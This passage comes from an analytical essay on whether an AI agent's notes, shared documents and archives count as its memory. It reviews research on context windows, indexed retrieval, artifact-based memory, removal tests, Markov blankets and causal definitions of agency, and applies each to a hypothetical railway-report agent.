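In the second experiment, a user plans a trip with an agent over six turns. Early on, the user states five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian, and at the end asks the agent to list them. The agent can see only the last four messages, so by then the requirements are no longer in its context window. Khan and Lipizzi ran each version of the agent five times with each of four GPT-5 models.

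| Version of the agent | Average recalled, of 5 |
|---|---|
| No store | 0 |
| No store, with a warning that its context window is short | 0 |
| No store, with an instruction to restate every requirement in each reply | 5.0 |
| A store it can write to and search | 3.6 to 4.8, depending on the model |
| The same store, with a filter against near-duplicates | 4.8 to 5.0 |

The zeros are unsurprising because those agents had no way to recover the requirements. The agent that restated everything did best and is the more useful comparison. It kept its memory inside the narrow boundary by copying the contents forward before they disappeared.

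The store's advantage is cost. In a 25-turn version, restating and the store with the filter both got full marks from a model that judged the answers. Restating cost 1.23 to 1.58 times as much as running the agent with no memory, compared with 1.00 to 1.26 times for the store. The gap should widen with more facts to restate, but Khan and Lipizzi didn't test more than five. They note that a store taking 100 milliseconds would have produced the same recall, so this experiment supports having a store but isn't evidence that the store needs to be fast.

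The agents with an unfiltered store lost points because they saved up to four versions of the same requirement, then searched the store only once, at the end, with a tool that returned at most eight entries. Duplicates took up some of those eight places. The store had kept everything the agents wrote to it, but in all twenty runs the final reply contained exactly the requirements that the search had returned.

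By Khan and Lipizzi's own standard, then, a store that returned results in microseconds was not working memory for these agents, because they hardly consulted it. It was much closer to working memory for the code that checked the security alerts, which searched it before every investigation until the budget ran out.

### Counting page reads

Fast lookups are not much use if the agent needs thousands of them to find one fact. Mainen, in *The Library Theorem* (March 2026), compares stores by how many pages an agent has to read. A page read is one tool call that brings one page of the store into the context window. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

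- The context window is limited, so the agent sees the store one page at a time.
- Every item has an exact name, and the names can be put in order.
- The store with an index already has one, and keeping it up to date is cheap.
- Without an index, the agent can only read one page after another until it finds the item.

Under these assumptions, the number of reads without an index grows in proportion to N, the number of items. With an index, it grows in proportion to log N, because each index page narrows the search to a much smaller part of the store.

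Suppose an archive holds 100,000 entries on 10,000 pages. If the pages are in no particular order and have no index, the agent reads about 5,000 of them on average to find an entry. If they are in alphabetical order, it can open the middle page, rule out half the archive and repeat, which takes at most 14 reads. An index can reduce this to 3 reads. If the top page of the index points to 100 section pages, and each of those points to 100 pages of entries, the agent reads only the top page, one section page and one page of entries.

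The difference adds up when an agent repeatedly searches its own growing notes. If it writes one page at every step and then searches everything written so far, in the worst case it reads 1 page at the first step, 2 at the second and so on, for a total of T(T + 1)/2 page reads after T steps. After 1,000 steps, that is 500,500 page reads, compared with at most 3,000 for an agent with the index above.

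Mainen tested the idea by asking models to find items in stores with ten entries to a page. These are the typical numbers of page reads, not counting the index itself:

| Model and organisation | 100 items | 500 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, random order | 6 | 22 | 133 |
| GPT-4o-mini, alphabetical order | 5 | 21 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini, index | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, alphabetical order | 2 | 5 | Not reported |
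| GPT-5.4, index | 1 | 1 | Not reported |

Alphabetical order hardly helped GPT-4o-mini, which lost track of which pages it had ruled out, but GPT-5.4 searched almost as efficiently as possible. A stronger model can therefore make up for some missing organisation, and the same store may count as well organised for one model and badly organised for another. In the larger stores, a deliberately corrupted index led to more page reads than random order did, so a wrong index can be worse than none.

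The theorem's comparison also makes ordinary files look worse than they are in real systems. Many harnesses let a model run a text search, in which a program scans the whole file and returns only the matching lines, so the model reads one short result even though the file has no index. Mainen's count for the unindexed store applies when the model has to scan the file itself. The example agent's notes file is probably short enough to read in one go, so neither an index nor a search would help the agent much.

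### When the model bypasses the store

An index helps only if the model uses it. Mainen tested separate stores of random strings, numbers and encyclopedia entries. With 500 items and a two-level index, accuracy was 90 per cent on the strings and 100 per cent on the numbers but only 43 per cent on the encyclopedia entries. With 200 encyclopedia entries, accuracy was 27 per cent, and 22 of 30 runs reached their 100,000-token limit. In most of those runs, the model never opened a page of entries and answered from its training instead.

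Mainen's explanation is that knowledge in the weights competes with the lookup. A model can't have learned a random string in training, so it has to read the page, but it may already have a plausible answer about a real word. This is probably part of the explanation, but familiar content alone can't account for the failure, because accuracy was 100 per cent when the same 200 encyclopedia entries had a simple one-level index. Perhaps the extra level gave the model more opportunities to abandon the lookup.

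He concludes that a store extends an agent's thinking only when the agent consults it and treats it as the authority. Khan and Lipizzi equate this requirement with Clark and Chalmers's automatic endorsement. The example agent could fail to meet it. The model may have learned a passenger figure for 1962 in training, and it could put that figure in the draft without reopening its notes, where it had written that two sources disagree. The notes could then have no effect on the report, even if they were fast, well organised and correct.

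Mainen recommends using language models to build an index and ordinary programs to follow it, since a program won't skip a lookup just because the answer seems familiar. The alert-checking code worked in a similar way. As with Digital Andy, the agent is consulting the store in this setup only if the harness counts as part of the agent.

### A slow archive with a good index

The two measures give different results for an internet archive that is slow but well indexed. Bai and colleagues found a median delay of 1.19 seconds for tool calls in a test of web search and browsing, and one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more. *SAGA* (2026) gives a median of 850 milliseconds for web calls. With a delay of 1.19 seconds, Khan and Lipizzi's formula allows about one lookup every eleven steps if each step takes one second, or about one every two steps if each takes five seconds. The archive is too slow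 to be working memory, but it could still be long-term memory, like Otto's notebook.

On Mainen's measure the archive does well, because the agent needs only three page reads to find an entry among 100,000. His measure ignores how long each read takes, just as the formula ignores how many lookups the agent needs. We can combine them by assuming that every page read costs a one-second model step plus the store's own delay:

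| Store with 10,000 pages | Page reads | Time to find one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, no index | 5,000 | 83 minutes |
| Slow, no index | 5,000 | About 3 hours |
| Fast, with an index | 3 | 3 seconds |
| Slow, with an index | 3 | About 7 seconds |

For a store this large, an index matters far more than speed. The slow archive with an index is hundreds of times quicker to use than the fast store without one, because the model's reading takes up most of the time. Speed matters more when a single lookup is enough and the agent needs one at every step, as in the alert experiment.

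Mainen argues that a model with an indexed file system is a different thinking system rather than a model with a tool. The theorem doesn't establish this, since it concerns only the number of reads. Khan and Lipizzi claim only that a fast store can do the same job as the context window. In reply to Adams and Aizawa's objection about coupling, they concede that no measurement of speed can show that a store is part of a thinking process.

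A store's speed and organisation cannot determine whose memory it is. The archive's index works the same for every user, so a historian can also find an entry in three page reads. If the index were enough to make the archive part of the example agent's memory, the archive would be part of the historian's memory too.

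## Testing a store by taking it away

If a store serves as an agent's memory, the agent should do worse without it. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, by John Martin and colleagues, proposes a stricter test. An environment serves as an agent's memory if the agent needs more capacity to do equally well without traces of the past in the environment. Capacity means the amount of storage inside the agent, such as the number of learnable weights.

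The argument assumes that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity and that this capacity can come only from the agent or its environment. So if an agent reaches the same goal with fewer weights in one environment than in another, the first environment must have supplied the difference.

### Traces that make the past certain

Martin and colleagues call these traces artifacts. An artifact is an observation that makes some different, earlier observation certain. If o is the artifact, seen at step t, and o′ is the observation from an earlier step s, then:

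P(Oₛ = o′ | Oₜ = o) = 1

In their example, a reader named Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she continues. At any step she sees a folded page (A), an unfolded page (B) or something unrelated (C). Whenever she sees A, she must have seen B earlier, so the folded page is an artifact of the unfolded one.

Suppose Alice always returns to the book three steps after she stops, and her observations from step 2 to step 5 are B, C, C, A. If we delete B, the remaining history has a gap at step 2, but A tells us that the gap contained B. The Artifact Reduction Theorem generalises this. For a history H with m observations (more than one) and at least one artifact, there is a shorter history H′ with m − 1 observations such that:

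I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

I measures how much one thing tells us about another, and Oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, so the shorter history predicts it just as well. The proof divides the information in H into two parts:

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; B | H′)

The last term is the information B adds once H′ is known. H′ contains A, and A determines B, so the term is zero.

The proof requires the artifact to show both that the earlier observation occurred and when. If Alice sometimes stayed away for longer, she could still infer from the folded page that she had been reading, but not when. The theorem also doesn't establish whether an agent will learn to use an artifact, so we need experiments to find out.

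### Two versions of the test

Let C and P be an agent's capacity and performance with artifacts, and C′ and P′ those of an agent of the same design without them. The condition that the experiments test is:

C < C′ and P ≥ P′

In other words, an agent with artifacts does at least as well as a larger agent without them.

The paper's formal definition considers agents with C′ ≤ C and requires P′ < P for all of them, which means that no agent of the same size or smaller can do as well without the artifacts. This requirement is also sensible, though an inequality seems to be the wrong way round. The mistake is probably in the next sentence, which gives C′ − C as an upper bound on the memory that the environment supplies, because that bound can't be above zero if C′ ≤ C. Martin's slides from May 2026 offer "a better definition" that combines both requirements.

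The combined version is safer because larger agents don't always do better. If an agent with 256 weights outperformed one with 400 when neither had any artifacts, it would meet the experimental condition with no help from its environment. In the results, performance doesn't rise quite as steadily with capacity as assumed in the slides.

### A grid with and without a path

The experiments take place on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, each with its own faint pattern. The agent sees the patterns around it, but not the walls, the goal or its own position. It earns one point each time it reaches the goal, then returns to the start. In some versions it can also see a path or a set of shapes.

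The simpler agents use linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels the agent sees. They have 16 to 576 weights per action. The table shows how many times they reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs for each setting.

| What is visible | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
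| Path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path, which veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks (circles, squares and other shapes) | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

Agents with 16 weights that could see the shortest path did far better than agents with 64 weights that could not. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path supplied at most 48 weights per action, the difference between 64 and 16. Their figures suggest that it supplied at least 48, because the agents with 64 weights were still far behind. Agents without the path caught up somewhere between 64 and 256 weights, so the path probably supplied between 48 and 240.

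However, a linear agent has one weight for each pixel it can see, so an agent with fewer weights also has a narrower view. This makes it hard to say how much of the difference is due to memory. The other agents avoid this problem because they see the same area whatever their size. They use a DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each move. The shortest path helped these agents at every size, but usually by less than it helped the linear agents. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer reached the goal 4,313 times with the path visible, compared with 4,179 for a network with 32 units per layer and no path, though a gap that small could be chance.

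Random paths helped linear agents with 64 or more weights, even though an agent would gain little by following a path that doesn't lead to the goal. The paths may have helped because any distinctive mark makes it easier to tell places apart. By the researchers' count, linear agents met the condition three times with the longer path, twice each with the misleading and random paths, and once with landmarks. The DQN agents met it twice each with the longer path and landmarks, once with the random path, and never with the misleading one.

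### Traces that nobody meant as memory

In the last experiment, the agent leaves a noisy line behind it as it moves, and the line gradually fades. This case is the closest to the example agent's notes and the slime mould's trail, because the agent makes the trace itself. It is also the weakest result, since the condition held at a statistically significant level at only one capacity, where agents with 256 weights and a trail did better than agents with 400 weights and no trail.

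Even that result arises partly because agents with 256 weights and no trail, oddly, already reached the goal more often than agents with 400 weights (6,842 times versus 6,434). The trail raised the total at 256 weights to 7,599, but the runs varied enough that this increase could be due to chance. Martin writes in the slides that the definition is "approximately satisfied" in a few cases. The experiment used only linear agents, because the DQN agents couldn't learn a good policy while the grid kept changing.

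The agents earned points only for reaching the goal, not for leaving or following a trail. If the trail helped, they were using it as memory without being told to. The example agent could do something similar with the shared document. The draft is written for readers, but on Wednesday morning the agent can also use its finished sections to see which railway lines it has covered. A removal test could reveal this use even if no designer had labelled the document as memory.

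### Rooms, landmarks and other agents' paths

The definition of an artifact includes some things that record nothing. If a room has only one door, an agent that sees the inside must have seen the door earlier, so the inside counts as an artifact of the door. But the room would look the same if nobody had ever entered it. The slides add a condition on what the agent observes between the two moments, but still don't require the earlier event to have left a mark.

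One possible reply is that being an artifact isn't enough, since the agent must also do worse without it. That excludes many rooms, but not all. Suppose two doors lead to rooms with different wallpaper, and the agent later earns a reward for naming the door it used. The agent can use the wallpaper instead of remembering the door, so the wallpaper could pass the whole test.

The example agent's notes don't strictly meet the definition. An administrator might have altered Tuesday's line about the 1962 figures, so we can't be certain from reading it that the agent saw two conflicting sources. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that some external memory is less than certain but leave it for later work.

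Requiring certainty also causes trouble when someone builds the version without artifacts. Under the formal definition, making the link between the two observations slightly uncertain is enough to remove an artifact. If Alice's folded page were right 99 per cent of the time, it would no longer be an artifact, but she would hardly notice the difference. The experiments made a much better comparison by removing the paths altogether.

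Landmarks and other agents' paths raise a different problem, because the agent never wrote them. The researchers reply that information is written when the agent first visits a place and retrieved when it returns. This explanation fits the agent's own trail, but a fixed landmark is the same before and after the visit, and only the agent's weights change. This change seems more like ordinary learning than writing to the environment.

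The researchers also compare their artifacts with three conditions for external memory that draw on Michaelian's work: a memory should be useful, it should be able to change, and something should select what is relevant. Fixed landmarks can't change but still help, so the researchers suggest that reading may be more fundamental than writing and that the conditions may need revising. This is reasonable as a conclusion about what helps an agent navigate, but it leaves no clear difference between a memory and any other useful information. A street sign that was there before a visitor arrived could count as part of the visitor's memory.

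The visible shortest path has the same problem, since it gives the agent directions it may never have known. The path may make the task easier rather than store anything for the agent, in which case the capacity needed to reach the goal isn't fixed. The agent needs fewer weights either way, so the experiments can't show whether the path is storing information for the agent or just making the task easier.

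### Removing the notes and the archive

To try the test on the example agent, we need a task that requires memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which two situations look alike to an agent but call for incompatible actions. A tester could prepare two versions of the railway task with identical drafts on Wednesday morning. Tuesday's sources agreed about passenger numbers for 1962 in one version and disagreed in the other. The agent should email the museum only if the sources disagreed.

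The tester then runs the task several times with every store in place, several times without the notes file, and several times without the archive. The model, the other tools and the limit on tool calls should stay the same. When removing the notes file, the tester also has to remove the instruction to read it, or the agent may waste calls looking for it.

The timing of the file's removal also matters. The agents on the grid learned separately in each version, so they could adapt to having no path. Removing the notes on Monday gives the example agent a similar chance to adapt, and it might start leaving reminders in the shared document. Removing them on Wednesday night measures how much the agent has come to rely on them.

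So far this shows only whether the agent does worse. To find out whether more internal capacity could replace a store, the tester can let the harness carry some text from earlier sessions into each morning's context window. Suppose the editors mark the finished reports out of 100, with these invented results:

| Stores available | Text carried over | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 80 |
| No notes | None | 62 |
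| No notes | 20,000 tokens | 70 |
| No notes | 100,000 tokens | 80 |
| No archive | None | 35 |
| No archive | 100,000 tokens | 36 |

Removing the archive does more damage than removing the notes, but that doesn't make the archive more like memory, since a research report needs sources. Whether the carried-over text can replace what was removed is more informative. It can replace the notes, which contain what the agent has already read or written, but not archive pages the agent has never seen.

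The results could differ if capacity meant model size, because a larger model may already know more about railways. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports that retrieval from an outside store helped small models most, and that the benefit had largely levelled off by 3 billion parameters. Between 72 and 92 per cent of the gain remained when the store reused text from the model's own training. Such a store is closer to memory than a library of unread books is, because it returns text the model was trained on. By this measure, some of the archive might also count as memory.

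Comparing models of different sizes is harder than changing the amount of carried-over text. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends first matching the models' training, context costs and access to documents. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with suitable retrieval could perform nearly as well as larger systems on scholarly tasks, especially when answers needed citations, but that model size still mattered for reasoning. A larger model without notes might therefore earn the same mark as the example agent by writing a better report, even though it remembered less about the week.

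### What a drop in performance can show

A drop in performance shows that the agent relied on whatever the tester removed, but not that it relied on it as memory. Without its calculator, the example agent would probably make more mistakes in its passenger figures, although the calculator stores nothing. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, raises a similar problem about people. Stopping someone's legs would keep them from finding the way out of a maze, but nobody thinks that this makes legs part of spatial memory.

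Some stores are also tools. Du reports that Voyager, an agent that builds up a library of skills, reached its milestones 15.3 times more slowly without the library. Removing the library takes away both a record of what the agent has learned and the means to act on it, so we can't attribute the slowdown to the loss of memory alone.

A better control removes the stored content and leaves the rest of the system in place. *Remember When It Matters* did this with its separate memory agent, which inserts reminders into another agent's calls. Without the memory bank, the reminders still helped with some kinds of task, especially in telecoms, but on airline tasks the agent did worse than with no reminders. So some of the system's benefit came from having a second model give advice, and if the whole memory agent had been removed, that part would have been wrongly attributed to the store.

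A small drop in score can be misleading too, because one store may make up for the loss of another. *RecMem* (2026) describes a system with three kinds of memory for answering questions about long conversations. Its score fell from 81.10 to 79.94 without episodic memory, which holds summaries of events, and to 70.58 without semantic memory, which holds separate facts. The facts include details that the summaries leave out, so they can partly make up for missing summaries. So a tester who removes the example agent's notes should also test removing the notes and the draft together.

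Performance can even improve when a store is removed. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters answered 19.5 per cent of 200 questions correctly without retrieval and at most 12.5 per cent with it. Across the models tested, adding retrieved text turned 42 to 64 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones. These models were small, but an error in stored notes could also mislead a better model.

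The size of a drop also depends on the model and the task. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) tested two models on tasks called Diamond and Dragon. Removing stored images lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on both tasks more than replacing the memory's index with a plain search through a log. GPT-6 Astra showed the reverse on Dragon, scoring 9.7 without images and 9.3 without the index. The differences are close to the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence about which part matters more.

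A total collapse isn't necessarily better evidence of memory than a modest decline, because cutting an agent's power would also make it collapse. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, found that one agent's success rate over three attempts fell from 45 to 25 per cent without long-term memory. Removing short-term memory made agents essentially unusable.

Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, argue that experiments can show that something is not part of a thinking process but never that it is. They discuss a study in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. People usually looked back at the pattern more than once for each block, apparently to check its colour and position separately, and they did worse when the researchers hid the pattern. These results show that people relied on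 looking at the pattern, but they fit equally well whether the pattern was part of their thinking or only an outside aid. Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that the choice between these two descriptions depends on which explains more or is simpler.

To test only whether a store functions as memory, swapping it may be more useful than removing it. A tester could run the example agent twice, with different findings on Tuesday, and exchange the two notes files overnight. If the agent in one run then emails the museum about a conflict found only in the other, the notes are acting as a record of its past. Exchanging the two runs' calculators or copies of the archive would change nothing.

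## Testing the boundary by statistics and causes

A weakness of several earlier tests is that someone has to decide what the agent is before applying them. Two mathematical tests are meant to avoid this. One uses the statistical links between variables to find the agent's edge, and the other is used to identify parts of a system that would behave differently if their actions had different effects.

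### What a Markov blanket is

The Markov blanket of a variable, or of a group of variables, is the smallest set of other variables that makes it independent of everything else once we know their values. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's 1988 work on reasoning with probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a burglar alarm. John, a neighbour, phones the owner when he hears the alarm, but his tinnitus means he sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The alarm and the tinnitus are the blanket of John's call, because once we know whether the alarm rang and how bad his tinnitus is, learning that there was a burglar tells us nothing more about whether he will phone.

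The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his followers give blankets a much larger role. Their free energy principle describes living systems as predicting what they will sense and acting to make those predictions come true. According to *Answering Schrödinger's question*, this requires a distinction between states that belong to the system and states that don't, which a blanket provides. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the inside can't influence, and active states, which the outside can't influence. The paper's examples include the surface of a cell and a carefully chosen set of nodes on the World Wide Web.

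*Multiscale integration* goes further, claiming that blankets can answer questions about what exists, because a system's own dynamics produce them. If so, the example agent's activity might determine where its memory ends, regardless of why anyone asks.

### Five variables and a notes file

We can try this on a small network. Let x be the model with its context window, n the notes file, s the input from outside, a the output and w the outside world. The model has direct links to n, s and a, and the world has direct links to s and a. If only the model touches the file, n has no other links. The links have no direction, so each one contributes a factor to the joint probability:

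P(x, n, s, a, w) ∝ f₁(x, n) · f₂(x, s) · f₃(x, a) · f₄(s, w) · f₅(a, w)

Once we know s and a, the first three factors depend only on x and n, and the last two only on w. The probability therefore splits into two parts:

P(x, n, w | s, a) = P(x, n | s, a) · P(w | s, a)

So a and s screen off the model and its notes from the world. But the model alone also has a blanket, made up of n, a and s. Since both the narrow boundary and the wide one have a blanket, we can't use the test to choose between them.

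If the editors can also change the file, n has a direct link to w, which adds a factor f₆(n, w). In general, the probability then no longer splits, even when we know s and a.

| Inside the boundary | Blanket if the file is private | Blanket if the editors also change it |
|---|---|---|
| x | n, s, a | n, s, a |
| x and n | s, a | s, a, w |

In the last cell, the blanket includes the whole outside world. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that an editor has found the correct passenger figure for 1962. If she finds it, she adds it to the notes four times in five, and nobody else would add it. If the figure isn't in the notes, the chance that she has found it falls from 1/2 to 1/6, even if the agent's inputs and outputs give no information about her.

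A private file can therefore be inside the boundary, but a file that others edit can't if s and a are supposed to be the agent's only connection to the world. Letting others read the file also creates another connection. If an editor reads the line about 1962 and phones the museum herself, her call depends on the notes even though the agent's outputs contain nothing about them.

A notes file fails the strict control test as soon as the editors gain write access. It still passes the statistical test if they never use that access, because an unused permission creates no dependence.

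On the narrow boundary, a shared file is part of the model's blanket, but it also fits neither of Friston's categories, sensory and active states. It isn't sensory because the model writes to it, and it isn't active because the editors write to it. A private file counts as active, since only the model writes to it.

Defenders of the free energy principle may not mind that both boundaries have a blanket. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes living systems as having nested boundaries. The model could then have one boundary, and the model together with its notes could have another. This view is coherent, but it doesn't help a tester decide whether to reset the notes between trials.

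### Blankets over time

The network above shows a single moment, but an agent with a memory behaves differently over time. On Wednesday morning the agent is drafting a paragraph about bridges, so its current input (s) and output (a) are all about bridges. Its private notes still contain Tuesday's line that two sources disagree about 1962, so they carry information about the archive that the current s and a don't. The blanket fails at that moment because the file has kept earlier information, as a memory should.

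Virgo, Rosas and Biehl make the general point in a reply published with Bruineberg and colleagues' paper. They argue that a loop of sensing and acting doesn't guarantee a blanket at a single moment, and that there is often reason to expect none. Under mild assumptions, however, the inside and the outside are independent once we know the full history of inputs and outputs. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) similarly states the condition for paths through time instead of momentary states:

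P(η, μ | b) = P(η | b) · P(μ | b)

Here η is the path of the outside, μ the path of the inside and b the path of the boundary between them.

The private notes pass the test again when it uses the full history, because anyone who knows everything the agent has read and sent since Monday already knows what it found about 1962. A file that the editors also change still fails, because their edits reach it without passing through s. A designer could check this roughly by comparing the notes with the harness's log, since every change to a private file should match a write by the model.

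Histories also give a way to compare agents. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) treats two objects as equivalent if replacing the inside of one with the inside of the other doesn't change the probabilities of its boundary's paths. The example agent could be equivalent to an agent that keeps all five days in one long context window if we use the wide boundary, because requests to read the notes happen inside it. They aren't equivalent on the narrow boundary, because only the example agent sends such requests.

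### A modelling device or a real edge?

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature confuses a "Pearl blanket", which belongs to a model and helps a scientist work out which variables matter for a calculation, with a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They compare the mistake to treating the contour lines on a map as features of the landscape.

Bruineberg and colleagues use a simulation Friston published in 2013 as one of their main examples. Particles moved through a fluid until they formed a clump. Friston picked the eight most strongly connected particles as the inside, then traced their blanket, which surrounded them like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the analysis counted electrochemical forces but ignored other forces, and that a different threshold for counting particles as connected would have given a very different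 network. The particles affected only their neighbours, so a ring around the chosen eight is unsurprising.

They have two further objections. The first is that a blanket can include objects outside the body. In a network with arrows, a variable's blanket includes its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. A doctor's hammer and a patient's own intention can both make a leg kick, so the hammer is in the blanket of the patient's motor command. The second objection is that a blanket depends on which variables someone has put in the model.

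Both problems arise with the notes file. The model receives its notes as a tool result, through the same channel as an archive page, so we could reasonably draw arrows from both n and w to s. The notes and the world then share an effect, which puts w in the blanket of x and n even though nobody else touches the file. (A passenger figure that appears in the input but not in the notes must have come from outside.) The problem disappears if we split s into text from the notes and text from elsewhere. Whether the file passes therefore depends on how we draw the input, even though the agent is the same in both cases.

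Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that anyone who treats blankets as real edges needs a reason to prefer one model of the system to another. Once they have that reason, the blanket may not add much. Accepting only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy doesn't help either, because that description also fits the mechanical governor that regulates a steam engine.

The replies disagree about how serious this is. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that the two kinds of blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one for static inference and one for systems that change over time. This may answer the charge of confusion, but it doesn't tell us how to draw boundaries. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) welcome the distinction but see a continuum between the two readings. *The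 emperor has no blanket!* (2022) holds that the criticism should go further, because Friston blankets wouldn't establish what their supporters want them to even if we accepted them.

Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono reply that living and thinking systems create their own boundaries, while the free energy principle takes a Markov blanket for granted. Otto's notebook, for example, became part of his memory only because he learned to carry it and write in it. Veit and Browning reply that finding the boundary that matters requires knowing what an organism is for, which they think only evolutionary theory can explain. The example agent didn't evolve, but it has a job, and that job is a better guide to which stores matter than the network is.

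*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a reply to a separate critique, defends blankets with mathematical results showing that the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of variables grows, provided we accept "soft" blankets, which separate inside from outside only approximately. This would protect the principle from the objection that some systems have no blanket. But if almost every large system has one, finding a blanket around the model and its notes would be very weak evidence that they form an agent.

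### Would it act differently?

The causal test requires an experiment as well as observation. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse chooses a direction, but ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so a sensible mouse chooses right. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse can learn this from repeated trials, it starts choosing left.

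In the formal version, every variable has a mechanism, which is the rule for how it depends on its causes. A choice is a decision if its mechanism passes two checks:

1. It changes when the experimenter changes the mechanism of something later, such as where the cheese tends to be.
2. It stops responding to that change when the experimenter cuts the choice off from all its effects.

The second check excludes things that change for some other reason. A similar cut separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means.

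A tester could use this on the example agent's notes by telling the agent that the file will be empty every morning. If the agent stops writing notes, or moves its reminders to the shared document, it was probably writing the notes for their later effect. If it carries on as before, the notes may be only a habit from training.

### The model, the notes and the harness

Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is generally not an agent once training has stopped, because it can no longer adapt. They consider the training process an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

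The example agent's weights don't change either, but its model can still respond to what it reads. If the standing instructions said that the email tool now publishes every message, the model would probably write to the museum more carefully. Whether this counts as adapting depends on how we classify the announcement. If it is one of the inputs, only an input has changed and the rule from inputs to outputs is the same as before, so the model fails. If it is part of the background, the rule for writing emails has changed and the model passes.

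The notes matter when the agent has to learn about a change for itself. Suppose that on Tuesday the archive's search starts returning the oldest pages first. The agent notices and begins adding dates to its searches. On Wednesday the model has a fresh context window and would search in the old way unless the notes mention the change. The model can adapt within a session using its context window, but it needs the notes to adapt from one day to the next. For a five-day task, this is some evidence for the wide boundary.

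The notes file alone fails the test because it saves whatever the model writes, regardless of the consequences. An ordinary harness is like the thermostat. If its summaries began to ruin the report, the harness would keep replacing text at the same point until its developers changed its code. A harness with a controller that learns from success, such as MemCon, could pass.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

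These results assume that we have included the right variables, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which ones we include. In their example, a model includes the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and the accuracy of its readings. The blueprint is then the decision and accuracy is the goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it
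leaves out accuracy instead, the thermometer becomes the goal.

The example agent's notes can change roles in the same way:

| Variables included | Decision | Goal | Role of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's writing, notes, quality of the report | Model's writing | Quality of the report | A means |
| Notes, quality of the report | Notes | Quality of the report | The decision |
| Model's writing, notes | Model's writing | Notes | The goal |

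Every row is true. Someone who left out the model's writing would find that the notes adapt to whatever improves the report, and might conclude that the file itself was making decisions.

The choice of variables also affects how many agents there are. In one common design for learning systems, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different goals when they include all the variables and one agent when they include fewer, and they consider both descriptions accurate. But a diagram that treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a non-agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

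Their procedure can also merge agents that should be separate. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to fix in later work. The example agent and its two editors all want a good report, and if their goals were identical, the procedure would count them as one agent. The tester would then have to separate them before asking whose memory the shared document is.

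## Documents, internet archives and tools judged by the tests

The five tests measure different things, so they can give different results for the same store. The role and removal tests best show whether a store works as memory. The control and statistical tests are more useful for deciding whether the agent can safely treat what it finds there as its own.

To compare three kinds of document, suppose the editors also give the example agent a progress page on their public website, which anyone can read but only the agent can change. Here are reasonable verdicts for the five days. A verdict of "memory" means that a wide boundary should include the store.

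| Case | Evidence for memory | Evidence against | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes file | Control, role, removal | Too slow to be working memory | Memory, because the agent writes it, relies on it and shares it with nobody |
| Shared document | Role, for the agent's own sentences | Control and statistics | Environment, because editors change it, except for sentences marked as the agent's |
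| Public progress page | Control | Role and statistics | Environment, because readers act on it and the agent never reads it back |
| Archive page by someone else | Good organisation | Control, role, removal | Environment, because the agent neither wrote nor accepted it |
| Archived copy of the agent's own earlier report | Removal, and partly role | Control | Environment, unless the agent can tell that it wrote the report |
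| Calculator | None | It stores nothing | Not memory, because it only computes |
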